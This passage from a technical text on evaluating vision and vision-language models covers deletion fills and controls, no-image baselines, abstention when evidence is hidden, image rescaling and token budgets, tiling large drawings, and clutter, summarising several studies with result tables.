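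Filling a deleted region with an image generator can restore the evidence the deletion was meant to remove, because the generator produces content that fits the rest of the picture. Picard and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. If a tester deletes the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow, and the model's answer stays the same. If the tester deletes the dog instead, the generator adds snow there too, which strengthens the evidence the model was using.

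Picard and colleagues tested standard fills, and none both removed information well and kept the image similar to the network's usual inputs. With most of these fills, the network even predicted a class with high confidence when the fill covered the whole image. Picard and colleagues propose computing a separate fill for each network, an image that brings the activity in its second-to-last layer to zero. This balanced the two goals better, but it makes models harder to compare because each one gets different altered images.

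### Results that hold for several fills

A tester can deal with much of this by repeating the deletion with several fills and adding a control region. In the dog test, the control could be a square of lawn the same size as the square over the dog's head. The figures below are invented, with accuracy on unaltered images set at 90 percent.

| Fill | Accuracy with head hidden (%) | Accuracy with lawn hidden (%) | Difference (points) |
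|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Grey | 62 | 85 | 23 |
| Blur | 70 | 88 | 18 |

The drop from hiding the head ranges from 20 to 40 points depending on the fill, so no single figure for it means much. But with every fill, the drop is about 20 points larger than the drop from hiding the lawn. That difference is much better evidence that the model uses the head. If the difference had been 20 points with black and zero with grey and blur, the tester should have suspected that the black square itself was causing it.

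The control assumes that a fill does the same harm in both places, which may not be true. A black square might look like a doormat on a lawn and like a television on a dog's shoulders. Blur has a different weakness. A blurred head may still be recognisable, so the smaller drop from blurring partly reflects information that the blur didn't remove.

The same check works for comparing models. If model A loses less accuracy than model B with each of the black, grey, blurred and noisy fills, the ranking probably doesn't depend on the fill. If the order changes, the results show only that A is more robust to one kind of occluder and B to another.

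### Answering without the object

A small drop is also hard to interpret, because the model may not have been using the deleted object. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven open VLMs in *Seeing without Looking*, mainly using POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture.

Lan and colleagues first deleted 75 percent of the visual tokens at random, which lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about 3 percent. But they acknowledge that they deleted the tokens after the vision transformer had processed them, when attention may already have spread information about each patch to the others, so the small drop doesn't necessarily mean that the models need little of the image. To avoid this problem, they also blacked out parts of the image. The models' accuracy was 94 to 98 percent on whole images, 76 to 81 percent with three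 quarters of the area black, and 50 to 57 percent without any image, which is about what guessing would achieve.

Lan and colleagues present the token result under the heading "Vision is not Needed", but the no-image scores show that the models did need the picture. They also argue that if a model depends on fine detail, its accuracy should fall in proportion to the damage. There is no reason to expect that on POPE, where the right answer to half of the questions is "no". A model that answers "no" whenever it sees no sign of the object will still get all of those questions right when part of the image is hidden. If it also recognised 60 percent of the objects that were present, it would score 80 percent overall, and a careful person looking at a mostly black picture might do no better.

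Their tests on individual objects are more informative. They took questions where the right answer was "yes", located the object automatically, and blacked out either its exact shape or a rectangle around it. In a further test, they used Google's Gemini 3 to replace the object with an unrelated one. The table shows how often five of the models still answered "yes" on POPE.

| Model | Original (%) | Outline black (%) | Rectangle black (%) | Object replaced (%) |
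|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |

Lan and colleagues suggest that when an object is blacked out along its exact outline, the surrounding scene alone may be enough for a "yes". But a black patch in the exact shape of a baseball glove, at the end of a player's arm, still looks like a glove. Covering the object with a rectangle hides its shape and some of its surroundings, and this reduced "yes" answers by another 10 to 31 points across the seven models. Both losses contributed to the drop, but the test can't separate their effects.

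Replacing the object is a better test, because the altered image then has a definite right answer, "no". The models still answered "yes" to 27 to 63 percent of these questions, which is good evidence that they often infer an object from its surroundings. The rates depend on whether Gemini removed every instance of the object, since "yes" is still right if, for example, there is a second glove on the bench.

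Lan and colleagues also measured how strongly the models favoured "yes", as the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no". This margin was highest for the original images and near zero without an image. Hiding or replacing the object lowered it, but usually not below zero, so the models often still answered "yes".

### High scores without an image

Some benchmarks are much easier than POPE to answer without the images. *MIRAGE* (2026), a preprint with first author Mohammad Asadi of Stanford University, reports on tests in which leading models received questions about images but not the images. According to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, the tests covered 12 models and 20 fields, from satellite pictures to birds. One prompt asked for the type of tissue in a microscope slide. Models sometimes pointed out that there was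 no image, but most of the time they described one that didn't exist and based their answer on it. The effect was strongest in medicine, where the invented findings tended to be conditions that need urgent follow-up.

For every combination of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the additional accuracy that the images provided. In the notation for visual gain,

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\varnothing} > \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\varnothing} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Acc}_{\varnothing} > \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}$$

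so each model kept more than half of its score without seeing anything. How surprising this is depends on how easy it is to guess. On a yes-or-no test, a model that only guesses without the image gets 50 percent, which is always at least half of its clean score. Qwen3-VL-32B meets the criterion on POPE, with 50 percent from guessing and 46 points from the images, even though its score depends entirely on seeing the picture. With four options, guessing gives only 25 percent, so a model with a clean accuracy of 80 percent needs some other source of right answers to meet the criterion.

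*MIRAGE* gives stronger evidence that such sources exist. A text-only model with 3 billion parameters, trained on questions and answers without their images, outperformed all the leading multimodal models and human radiologists on a chest X-ray benchmark that it had not seen in training. The wording of the questions must therefore contain a lot of information about the answers. But this doesn't prove that the leading models, which were trained differently, got their scores in the same way.

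The no-image baseline also depends on the instructions. When the researchers told the models that the image was missing and asked them to guess, accuracy fell on most categories of questions. A tester measuring how much of a score comes from the text should therefore leave out the image and change nothing else, because a model told to guess may behave differently than it does during a sweep.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that is almost impossible to answer from the text alone. Its 85 items include counting the loops in a tangle of rope and following a path through a maze. The answers vary widely, so a guess is rarely right. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved only 2 of the 85 items without the image.

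But GPT-5.5 also solved only 2 items with the image when both tests used the lowest reasoning setting. At its highest setting, it solved 9, the best result of any model without tools, while three people averaged 96 percent. The table compares these results with Qwen3-VL-32B's in the tests by Lan and colleagues, which also included A-OKVQA, a benchmark that combines images with general knowledge.

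| Test | Accuracy with image (%) | Accuracy without image (%) | Visual gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 50 | 46 |
| A-OKVQA, Qwen3-VL-32B | 90 | 51 | 39 |
| Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |

A tester would learn nothing about GPT-5.5 from a deletion sweep on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark at this setting, because the model's accuracy cannot fall any further. A low no-image score is useful only if the model does well with the image. On A-OKVQA, the no-image score is too high to ignore. Lan and colleagues describe it as close to chance, but the multiple-choice questions normally have four options, so guessing would give about 25 percent. Qwen3-VL-32B probably answered many of these questions from general knowledge, and deleting any part of the image would have little effect on those answers.

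Before the sweep, a tester can remove questions that the model can answer without the image. To find them, the tester asks each question several times without the image, reordering the options each time. A model that is only guessing will rarely be right every time, so repeated success shows that it doesn't need the image. The remaining questions better measure what deletion takes away, but they are harder than the original set, so the tester has to measure accuracy on the unaltered images again.

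### When the right response is to decline

Sometimes deletion removes the only evidence for the answer. A model that guesses among four options will then be right about 25 percent of the time, while a model that responds "I can't tell" will score zero. In an ordinary sweep, the guesser would appear more robust to occlusion, though most people would rather rely on the model that abstains.

In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) separated these cases on 250 charts from scientific papers. They blurred a single element in a chart, such as a label, and asked about it. Some blurred elements were recoverable. For example, a reader can work out the number printed above a bar from the bar's height and the axis scale. Others, such as the name of one dataset among several, were unrecoverable. Human annotators checked which elements were recoverable.

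| Model | Acknowledged the problem, unrecoverable (%) | Right when it gave an answer, recoverable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 59 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 15 | 29 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 described the original charts almost equally well, scoring 90.2 and 91.6 out of 100. They were also fairly close on recoverable elements, but when nobody could have known the answer, GPT-5.2 usually made one up. When Oamen and colleagues blurred the label "Academic Funding" in one chart, GPT-5.2 read it as "Customer Support", which appeared nowhere in the figure. Across the eight models tested, only 5 to 14 percent of invented answers to unrecoverable items were right.

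Asking directly about an unreadable chart element seems to make GPT-5.2 more likely to invent an answer. It mentioned that the element was unreadable 8 percent of the time when asked about it directly, compared with 23 percent when asked only to describe the chart. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern, with 71 percent when asked directly and 59 percent when asked only for a description.

The right-hand column of the table covers only the cases where a model gave an answer, so a model could get a higher figure by declining the harder recoverable items. The table doesn't show how often Gemini 3.1 Pro declined when it could have worked out the answer. Too much caution is also a problem, for example if a model refuses to read half of the bars in a slightly blurred chart.

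*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) measured both kinds of error with pairs of short videos made in a physics simulator, showing, for example, a ball rolling down a ramp. The outcome is visible in one video of each pair and hidden by an opaque wall in the other, where the right response is to decline to answer. The table gives results for four models on the 202 pairs with a wall. The last column is from a second run, with instructions to respond "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient.

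| Model | Accuracy, outcome visible (%) | Declined, outcome hidden (%) | Declined after instruction, outcome hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 82.2 | 1.3 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 80.7 | 10.7 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.0 | 18.8 | 84.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.9 | 44.1 | 75.7 |

Without the instruction, the most accurate of these four models was also the least likely to decline. Pramono and colleagues combine the two abilities in one score:

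$$\mathrm{PECS} = \mathrm{Acc} \times \max(0,\ \mathrm{AbsRec} - \mathrm{FalseAbs})$$

Acc is the accuracy when the outcome is visible, AbsRec is the share of hidden outcomes on which the model declines to answer, and FalseAbs is the share of visible outcomes on which it declines. A model that always answers or always declines scores zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined on 2.6 percent of the visible outcomes, so its score is 0.739 × (0.441 − 0.026), or about 0.31. GPT-5 with high reasoning scored below 0.01.

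Adding a one-sentence instruction raised that model's rate of declining from 1.3 to 74.4 percent, while its accuracy changed by no more than a percentage point and its needless refusals rose only from 0.7 to 2.0 percent. So the model could often tell that the evidence was missing but didn't act on this by default. The standard instructions probably made it less likely to decline, because they presented it as part of a robot's control system and asked for a final answer. A tester should therefore treat a low rate of declining as a result for one particular prompt. The added instruction doesn't help every model, since Qwen3-VL-8B declined no more often with it than without it.

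Pramono and colleagues also looked inside Qwen3-VL-8B for the missing information. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to distinguish videos with a wall from videos without one, then tested it on unobstructed videos where some of the questions mentioned things that weren't there. Given one answerable and one unanswerable case, the classifier would rank them correctly about 91 percent of the time. These videos had no wall, so it must have picked up something more general. The 91 percent figure is somewhat too high because the researchers chose the best of the model's layers after seeing the test results.

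A model offered "unknown" as a third answer may not choose it, even when no other answer can be justified. When Lan and colleagues added this option to the POPE questions, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81 percent of images that were three-quarters noise but only 5 percent of images that were three-quarters black. With no image at all, it never chose "unknown". LLaVA-1.5-7B never chose it under any condition.

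### What a controlled deletion supports

In the dog test, hiding the head lowered the model's score by about 20 points more than hiding the lawn did, whichever fill the tester used. If the tester also removed the questions that the model could answer without a picture, this result is good evidence that the model uses the head when the rest of the photograph is visible. It doesn't show whether the model needed the head because the head was the only evidence or because the model failed to use the rest of the photograph.

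To find out, the tester can show the same altered photographs to people. Suppose that hiding the head produces 250 harmful flips, and that people can still identify the animal in 150 of these photographs from its body, legs and tail. Those 150 photographs still contained enough evidence, so the model's failure to use it is a weakness in recognition that better training might fix. In the other 100, people needed the head too. A wrong answer on these is weak evidence about the model's recognition, and it is more useful to count how often the model declined to answer. A model that declined on 80 of the 100 and answered wrongly on 20 is much safer to use than one that answered wrongly on all 100, although the two have the same accuracy.

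The drop also measures only the effect of deleting the head alone. As with Zeiler and Fergus's sliding square, a small drop can mean that another part was enough for the model to recognize the dog, so the tester should also hide the head and body together before concluding that the model ignores the head.

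## Changing the size of objects and images

Shrinking an image removes evidence gradually, rather than all at once as deleting part of it does, so size is another property that a sweep can alter in steps. If a tester shrinks a photograph of a dog far enough, the dog's head covers only a few pixels and is effectively hidden. However, "rescaling" can mean at least four different operations, and a model that performs well under one may fail under another.

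### Four ways to rescale

A VLM that cuts a photograph of 1,600 by 1,600 pixels into patches of 32 by 32 pixels gets 2,500 visual tokens, and a dog 320 pixels wide spans ten of them. The table shows what happens when a tester halves the dog's size in different ways. "Real detail" is the number of pixels that originally sampled the dog, not counting any that a program filled in later.

| Operation | Dog's share of the image width | Real detail across the dog (pixels) | Tokens across the dog |
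|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/5 | 320 | 10 |
| Shrink the dog, keep the frame | 1/10 | 160 | 5 |
| Shrink the whole photograph | 1/5 | 160 | 5 |
| Shrink the photograph, then re-enlarge it | 1/5 | 160 | 10 |
| Cut the model's token budget to a quarter | 1/5 | 320 | 5 |

Shrinking a dog inside a fixed frame reduces its share of the image, its fine detail, and the number of tokens that cover it, so a drop in accuracy could come from any of these changes. It also leaves a gap around the dog, which the tester must choose how to fill. Shrinking the whole photograph preserves the composition. Enlarging it back to its original size also preserves the pixel dimensions and the number of tokens, which isolates the loss of fine detail. Cutting the token budget leaves the file unchanged and affects only how finely the model divides the image.

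The row for shrinking the whole photograph doesn't hold for some models, because they turn every image into the same number of tokens, whatever its size in pixels. For them the dog would still span ten tokens, so shrinking the photograph would be the same test as shrinking and re-enlarging it.

### How size affects what the model receives

Most classifiers accept only one input size, often 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 224 reduces a bird 200 pixels wide to about 11 pixels. The classifier may then miss a bird that is easy to see in the original.

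Commercial VLMs resize images too, sometimes in undocumented ways. In *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) worked out the rules by sending each model blank images of different sizes and checking how many tokens the vendor billed. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4, the bill was about 1,090 tokens at every size. For GPT and Claude models, it rose with image size up to a limit, and the vendor usually shrinks images that exceed that limit. One GPT token covers 32 by 32 pixels of the resized image, and one Claude token covers 28 by 28.

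Size also matters inside a convolutional network because many of its layers keep only every second position in each direction to save computation. For example, if a row of fine stripes has the values 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, keeping every second value gives 1, 1, 1. If the stripes move by one pixel, the result is 0, 0, 0, so the row changes from white to black. This error is called aliasing, and it occurs whenever a pattern is too fine for the spacing of the samples. Blurring the row before sampling would prevent it.

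*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) showed that moving or resizing an image slightly could drastically change a network's prediction. Azulay and Weiss traced this to layers that ignore the sampling theorem, the rule for how closely a signal must be sampled. ResNet-50, for example, reduces a 224-pixel image to a grid of 7 by 7 positions. Only a shift of a multiple of 32 pixels moves the content by whole positions on that grid, and any other shift or change of size gives the network a different set of samples. Training on shifted and resized images made the networks stable only for images similar to their typical training images. The networks tested were from the mid-2010s, but the same mechanism probably contributed to the fragile regions that Srivastava and colleagues found by trimming two pixels.

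A vision transformer first cuts the image into patches, which samples it coarsely. A symbol 13 pixels wide may lie entirely within one 32-pixel patch, and the model then represents the symbol and the rest of the patch with a single list of numbers. A patch boundary may also cut the symbol in two. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2025) report that the internal representations of VLMs become unstable for details near or below the size of a patch. They think this is one reason the best of the models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged about 50 percent on simple perception tasks, while people averaged 96 percent.

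Because the position of the grid matters, a tester who varies size should put the object in several places at each size. Otherwise, a drop in performance at one size may occur only because a patch boundary cut through the object.

### Small details and the effect of cropping

One way to study the effect of size is to sort existing questions by how large the relevant detail is. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) did this in *MLLMs Know Where to Look* with TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. They called text small if its bounding box covered less than 0.5 percent of the image and large if it covered at least 5 percent. Every model they tested did worse on small text than on large text.

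That alone doesn't show that size is the cause, since small text might come with harder questions. So Zhang and colleagues cut out the smallest square containing the answer, enlarged it to the model's input size, and gave it to the model with the original photograph and the same question.

| Model | Small text (%) | Small text, with crop (%) | Large text (%) | Large text, with crop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
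| BLIP-2 | 12.1 | 55.8 | 36.3 | 45.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 21.8 | 69.6 | 45.3 | 53.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4 | 70.0 | 50.7 | 57.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4 | 70.4 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 75.6 | 69.2 | 71.7 |

With the crop, four of the five models did better on the small text than on the large text, so the questions about small text were not harder. They may even have been easier, in which case the effect of size is larger than the gap between the uncropped columns. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, and the gap was already much smaller for GPT-4o than for BLIP-2.

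Cropping enlarges the text, but it also shows the model where the answer is and removes everything else. Zhang and colleagues argue that the models didn't need to be shown where to look, because they already paid more attention to the correct region than to other regions of the same size, even when they answered wrongly. This makes it less likely that the models failed to find the text, but attention to a region doesn't prove that a model has identified it as the place to read.

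Shi and colleagues separated the effects of search area, tokens per symbol and image detail by changing one at a time. They gave GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reduced overviews of 14 large architectural drawings and a tool for requesting crops. The first version of the tool cut the region out of the overview without enlarging it, so the model had less to search but got no more tokens for each symbol. The second enlarged the same crop, which added tokens but no detail. The third took the crop from the original file, which also added detail. The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines the share of symbols found with the share of reported positions that are right, on a scale from 0 to 1.

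| Change | GPT-5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| From the whole overview to plain crops | −0.04 | +0.07 |
| From plain to enlarged crops | **+0.11** | +0.06 |
| From enlarged to original-detail crops | +0.01 | **+0.09** |

Only the two figures in bold are statistically distinguishable from zero. The extra tokens helped GPT-5.6, since enlarging a blurry crop improved its results without adding any new detail. Real detail helped Claude Sonnet 5.5 most. With only 14 drawings, the test could easily have missed real effects among the smaller figures.

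### Detail and size as separate causes

Zhang, Hu and colleagues had earlier separated detail from size with simpler images in *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024; journal version 2026). They placed random numbers of three, five or seven digits, 500 of each length, in the middle of a white image and asked five open models to read them.

To vary the detail, the researchers shrank the digits and then enlarged them again, keeping their size on the image constant. Scores rose steeply as the detail increased from about 4 to 8 pixels of letter height, then levelled off. The threshold was about 8 pixels for every model and every length of number. The researchers report that they also struggled to read the digits below that level, although they didn't test other people. The limit seems to come from the image, because the digits are barely legible below it.

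To vary the size, they fixed the detail at 8 and enlarged the digits by up to 5.5 times. This added no detail to the image, yet most of the models read the larger digits better, especially in longer numbers. The exception was Qwen-VL-Chat, which had been trained on about 25 million text-reading examples and did well at every size. LLaVA-1.5 was also fairly stable. So a model can fail on small digits even when the image has enough detail, and sensitivity to size varied between models in a way that the detail threshold did not.

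When a test shrinks an object in steps, accuracy can fall because too little detail remains or because the model has too few tokens to use that detail. If accuracy drops sharply at 10 pixels, the tester can enlarge the 10-pixel version and try again. If accuracy recovers, the model had enough detail but too few tokens to use it. If it doesn't, the tester should check whether people can still recognise the object before attributing the failure to the model.

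### Tokens per object

Shi and colleagues turned this into a quantity that anyone can calculate before sending an image. If an object is $m$ pixels wide in the original, $s$ is the factor by which all resizing changes the image, and a token covers $t$ by $t$ pixels, then the number of tokens along one side of the object is

$$S = \frac{ms}{t}$$

For an object that isn't square, $m$ is the square root of its width times its height.

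Their main example is a construction drawing of 11,236 by 7,698 pixels containing symbols 74 pixels across. Someone sends it whole to a model that accepts 2,500 tokens of 32 by 32 pixels. The model can take 2,500 × 1,024 = 2.56 million pixels, but the drawing has 86.5 million, so the scaling factor is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{2.56}{86.5}} \approx 0.172$$

The symbol shrinks to 74 × 0.172 ≈ 12.7 pixels across, or 12.7/32 ≈ 0.40 of the width of a token's patch. The patch has about six times the area of the symbol.

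$S$ grows only with the square root of the token budget, because the tokens have to cover two dimensions. Doubling the budget raises $S$ by only 41 percent. Increasing these symbols from 0.40 to 1.5 tokens a side would take (1.5/0.40)², or about 14 times the tokens, roughly 35,500 for the whole drawing.

To find out how many tokens models need, the researchers made images with eight copies of a target symbol and eight other symbols on a white background crossed by thin grey lines. They gave the model a picture of the target and asked for the position of every copy. A copy counted as found if the model gave a point within half a symbol's width of its centre, and recall is the share of copies found. Recall rose gradually with $S$, and the middle column of the table shows where it reached one half. For newer models, the researchers instead looked for where recall and precision (the share of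 reported positions that are right) both reached 90 percent.

| Model | $S$ for 50% recall | $S$ for 90% recall and precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.28 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.54 | not reached at 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.35 | – |
| Gemma 4 | 0.31 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.28 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | below 0.25 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | below 0.25 | – |
| GPT-5.6 | below 0.25 | 0.64 |
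| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 0.63 |
| GPT-6.1 | – | 0.57 |
| Gemini 4 | – | 0.29 |

The figures in the middle column for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 are extrapolated from a fitted curve, because these models found about half or more of the copies even at the smallest size tested. There were only six images per size, and the 95 percent interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 0.79 to 4.04. The two columns also come from different images and reasoning settings, so the gap between a model's two figures does not come only from the stricter requirement.

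Google's models show the clearest change between generations. Gemini 4 gets as many tokens per image as Gemini 3.8 Flash but reached 90 percent with less than half as many tokens per object, and the two uncertainty ranges don't overlap. GPT-6.1's lead over GPT-5.6 could be due to chance. Very small symbols may be a little too hard in these images because the drawing program dropped the lightest strokes when it shrank a symbol.

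Gemini 3.8 Flash also lets users change the token budget alone, by choosing among three budgets for the same file. With about 257, 1,090 and 2,210 tokens per image, its recall for 8-pixel symbols was 44, 54 and 71 percent. On composite floor plans, going from the low to the default budget raised F1 by 0.17 where $S$ had been below 1.5 and by 0.05 elsewhere. But tokens per object don't fully explain recall. At the low budget, Gemini 3.8 Flash divides an image exactly as Gemini 2.5 Flash does, and its recall on the same images was still 58 points higher.

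### When enlarging an image does harm

In the MMBench tests by Saxena and colleagues, enlarging images by interpolation reduced performance more than any other alteration, although enlargement should do no harm if more tokens help. Saxena and colleagues take such results as evidence that VLMs are "spatially fragile", and in particular that they perform poorly on resampled pixels.

The result for Gemma-3-12B makes this explanation doubtful. This model resizes every picture to 896 by 896 pixels, so if the tester only enlarges a photograph, the model's software shrinks it again and should produce almost the same picture as before. But at the strongest setting Gemma-3-12B lost 32.1 points, nearly three quarters of the 44.1 points it gained from having the images, so the alteration must have removed something from the picture.

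The most likely explanation is the loss of the photograph's edges. If the program enlarges the photograph but keeps the original frame, it cuts off whatever no longer fits. The visible share of the scene is then 1 divided by the square of the enlargement factor.

| Enlargement | Share of the scene left in the frame (%) | Drop for the Qwen models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 44 | 2.3 |
| 3 times | 11 | 13.1 |
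| 6 times | 3 | 28.7 |

A program that shrank the image and then enlarged it to the original size would remove fine detail instead. That is less likely to be the cause, because the benchmark has separate alterations for downsampling and pixelation, and at their strongest settings each lowered the score by less than the 10.3 points lost by turning the image upside down. Those settings may have been milder, however, so confirming the cause would require comparing an altered file with the original.

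If the program crops the images, the drop in accuracy mainly measures how much of the scene a model needs, as in the cropping experiments described earlier, and people would do worse too. In that case, a company whose software enlarges complete photographs before sending them to a model would have no reason to expect a 30-point loss.

Simply enlarging an image has more varied effects. When Shi and colleagues doubled the size of whole images containing 8-pixel symbols, GPT-5.6's recall rose from 65 to 83 percent, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's hardly changed, from 65 to 62 percent. As expected, doubling had no measurable effect across several symbol sizes on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemma 4, which use a fixed number of tokens.

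GPT-5.4, however, lost 60 points of recall when the images were enlarged. OpenAI's software shrank the enlarged images from 2,048 to about 1,600 pixels a side to fit the model's 2,500-token limit. Even at that size, an 8-pixel symbol should have been easier to find, because it spanned about 0.39 of a token instead of 0.25. Nothing was cut off, and no shift or rescaling of the answers could repair them, so the model wasn't just reporting positions on the wrong scale. The cause is unclear. Enlarging can therefore do harm, but the evidence suggests the problem lies in how one vendor handles oversized images rather than in a general weakness with interpolation.

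### Splitting a large image

One call to a vision model can't provide enough tokens for a large drawing with small symbols, so users usually split the drawing into tiles and send each one separately. But tiling can make objects smaller.

A common recipe enlarges or shrinks the drawing until the symbols are 44 pixels wide and then cuts it into tiles of 1,024 pixels. On the large construction drawing, this raises $S$ from 0.40 to about 1.4. Shi and colleagues also applied it to a small drawing of 2,489 by 1,301 pixels with symbols 142 pixels across. $S$ was 2.86 when GPT-5.4 received this drawing whole, and the recipe reduced it to 1.40. GPT-5.4 found every symbol in the whole drawing but only 75 percent in the tiles.

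When the recipe zoomed out like this, recall fell in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, and the fall was statistically significant in 12. The two exceptions were GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 on the architectural drawings, where they found nearly everything either way. On floor plans, GPT-5.6 gained 8 points from tiling where no tile zoomed out and lost 14 where some did. This contrast may be partly because models already do well on large symbols, so their scores have more room to fall than to rise.

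Shi and colleagues prove that splitting can't lower expected recall if it follows two rules, provided that the model meets two conditions. The rules are that no tile may show the objects at a smaller scale than the whole image did, and that neighbouring tiles must overlap by at least one object. The conditions, which together make a model monotone, are that on average

- showing the same region with more tokens doesn't lower recall, and
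- showing a smaller region at the same scale doesn't lower recall.

Because of the overlap between tiles, every object lies entirely within some tile. The condition about smaller regions guarantees that cutting out that tile at the original scale doesn't make the model less likely to find the object, and the condition about tokens guarantees the same for enlarging the tile. So the model finds the object at least as often in the enlarged tile as in the whole image, and summing over all objects proves the result.

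The theorem does not give the size of the gain. The table shows recall on 34 architectural drawings split into tiles so that each symbol spanned at least 1.5 tokens per side. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain.

| Model | Recall, whole drawing (%) | Recall, tiles (%) | Token cost compared with whole drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 97 | 100 | 8.6 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83 | 92 | 5.2 times |
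| Gemini 4 | 85 | 98* | 7.5 times |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62 | 90* | 7.6 times |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 37 | 56* | 6.1 times |

So with GPT-6.1, the user pays more than eight times as much for almost no improvement. These gains also combine two effects, because each tile enlarges the symbols and gives the model less to search and report.

### Where more pixels lowered recall

Shi and colleagues tested whether models are monotone using eight models and 12 specially made images, which gave 40 comparisons where the theory predicts the direction of the effect. The effect was significant and in the predicted direction in 24 comparisons, and none of the other 16 significantly contradicted the prediction. However, with only 12 images, the margins of error are wide enough that they could hide violations. For GPT-6.1, the estimated effect of showing a smaller region at the same scale ranges from a loss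 of 12 points to a gain of 24, so the test could have missed a loss of 5 points.

Their other experiments included 89 relevant comparisons, four of which contradicted the theory. All four involved OpenAI models that received larger images than in the standard tests. In one, GPT-5.4 lost 60 points on the enlarged images. In the other three, the researchers used a high-resolution setting to send architectural drawings at full resolution instead of reducing them to 1,600 pixels.

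| Model | Change in recall at full resolution (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −16 |
| GPT-5.6 | −18 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | −39 |

The full-resolution drawings contained all the information in the reduced ones and more, and each symbol was represented by more tokens. GPT-5.6 often reported about the right number of symbols but put them in the wrong places. Google's highest-resolution setting had no such effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose recall changed by only 1 point.

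In a size sweep on GPT-5.6, accuracy could rise as the drawing gets larger and then fall when the tester switches to the high-resolution setting. Someone who looked only at the pixel counts might conclude that the model has trouble with large symbols. Shi and colleagues recommend sending a few regions at two resolutions before using a new setting, to check that the higher resolution doesn't give worse results.

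### Whether the boundary belongs to the model, the interface or the image

A tester may want to report the smallest object that a model can find reliably. Suppose that a model needs 0.6 tokens per side to meet its requirement, which is close to the figures for GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and that the interface allows 2,500 tokens of 32 pixels. If an image of $W$ by $H$ pixels exceeds the budget of $N$ tokens, the smallest acceptable object in the original file is

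$$m^{*} = S^{*}\sqrt{\frac{WH}{N}}$$

where $S^{*}$ is the number of tokens per side that the model needs. For the large construction drawing, this gives 0.6 × √(86.5 million/2,500), or about 112 pixels. For the small drawing of 2,489 by 1,301 pixels, it gives about 22 pixels. In an image small enough to fit the budget without resizing, the limit is 0.6 × 32, or about 19 pixels, whatever the image's dimensions.

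The same model thus has a boundary of 112, 22 or 19 pixels, so a statement such as "reliable down to 20 pixels" is wrong for many of the images people will send. For at least one kind of task, the number of tokens needed is a property of the model, and the interface determines how many pixels that number corresponds to. The detail in the image sets a separate limit, because a symbol that was only 5 pixels wide in the original file may remain unreadable however many tokens the model uses for it.

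The tester should therefore report the boundary in tokens per object side, along with the resolution setting and the task. If the vendor doubles the token budget, the tester can calculate the new boundary in pixels from the formula and confirm it with a few paired images. If the vendor replaces the model, the tester has to run the sweep again.

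## Adding clutter

A tester can also add things around the dog in a photograph without changing the dog. Clutter is content irrelevant to the task, such as toys on the lawn. A single piece of clutter is called a distractor, and a distractor right beside the target, here the dog, is called a flanker.

A sweep can vary the number of distractors, their distance from the target, how much they look like it, and how closely they relate to the question. One cat beside the dog may change the answer even if ten tennis balls at the edge of the lawn do not. Distractors that mislead a model trained on single objects may not affect one trained on cluttered photographs.

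Adding an object to an image can easily change something else. A toy placed in front of a dog hides part of the dog. Zooming out to make room for more toys makes the dog smaller in the image. Supplying the clutter as extra images makes the model's input longer. A tester can't tell from a drop in accuracy alone which of these changes caused it.

### Crowding in people

Clutter can make an object harder for people to recognise even when it doesn't cover the object. A person looking at a fixed point can usually recognise a letter off to the side, but often can't when other letters appear close to it. Psychologists call this crowding.

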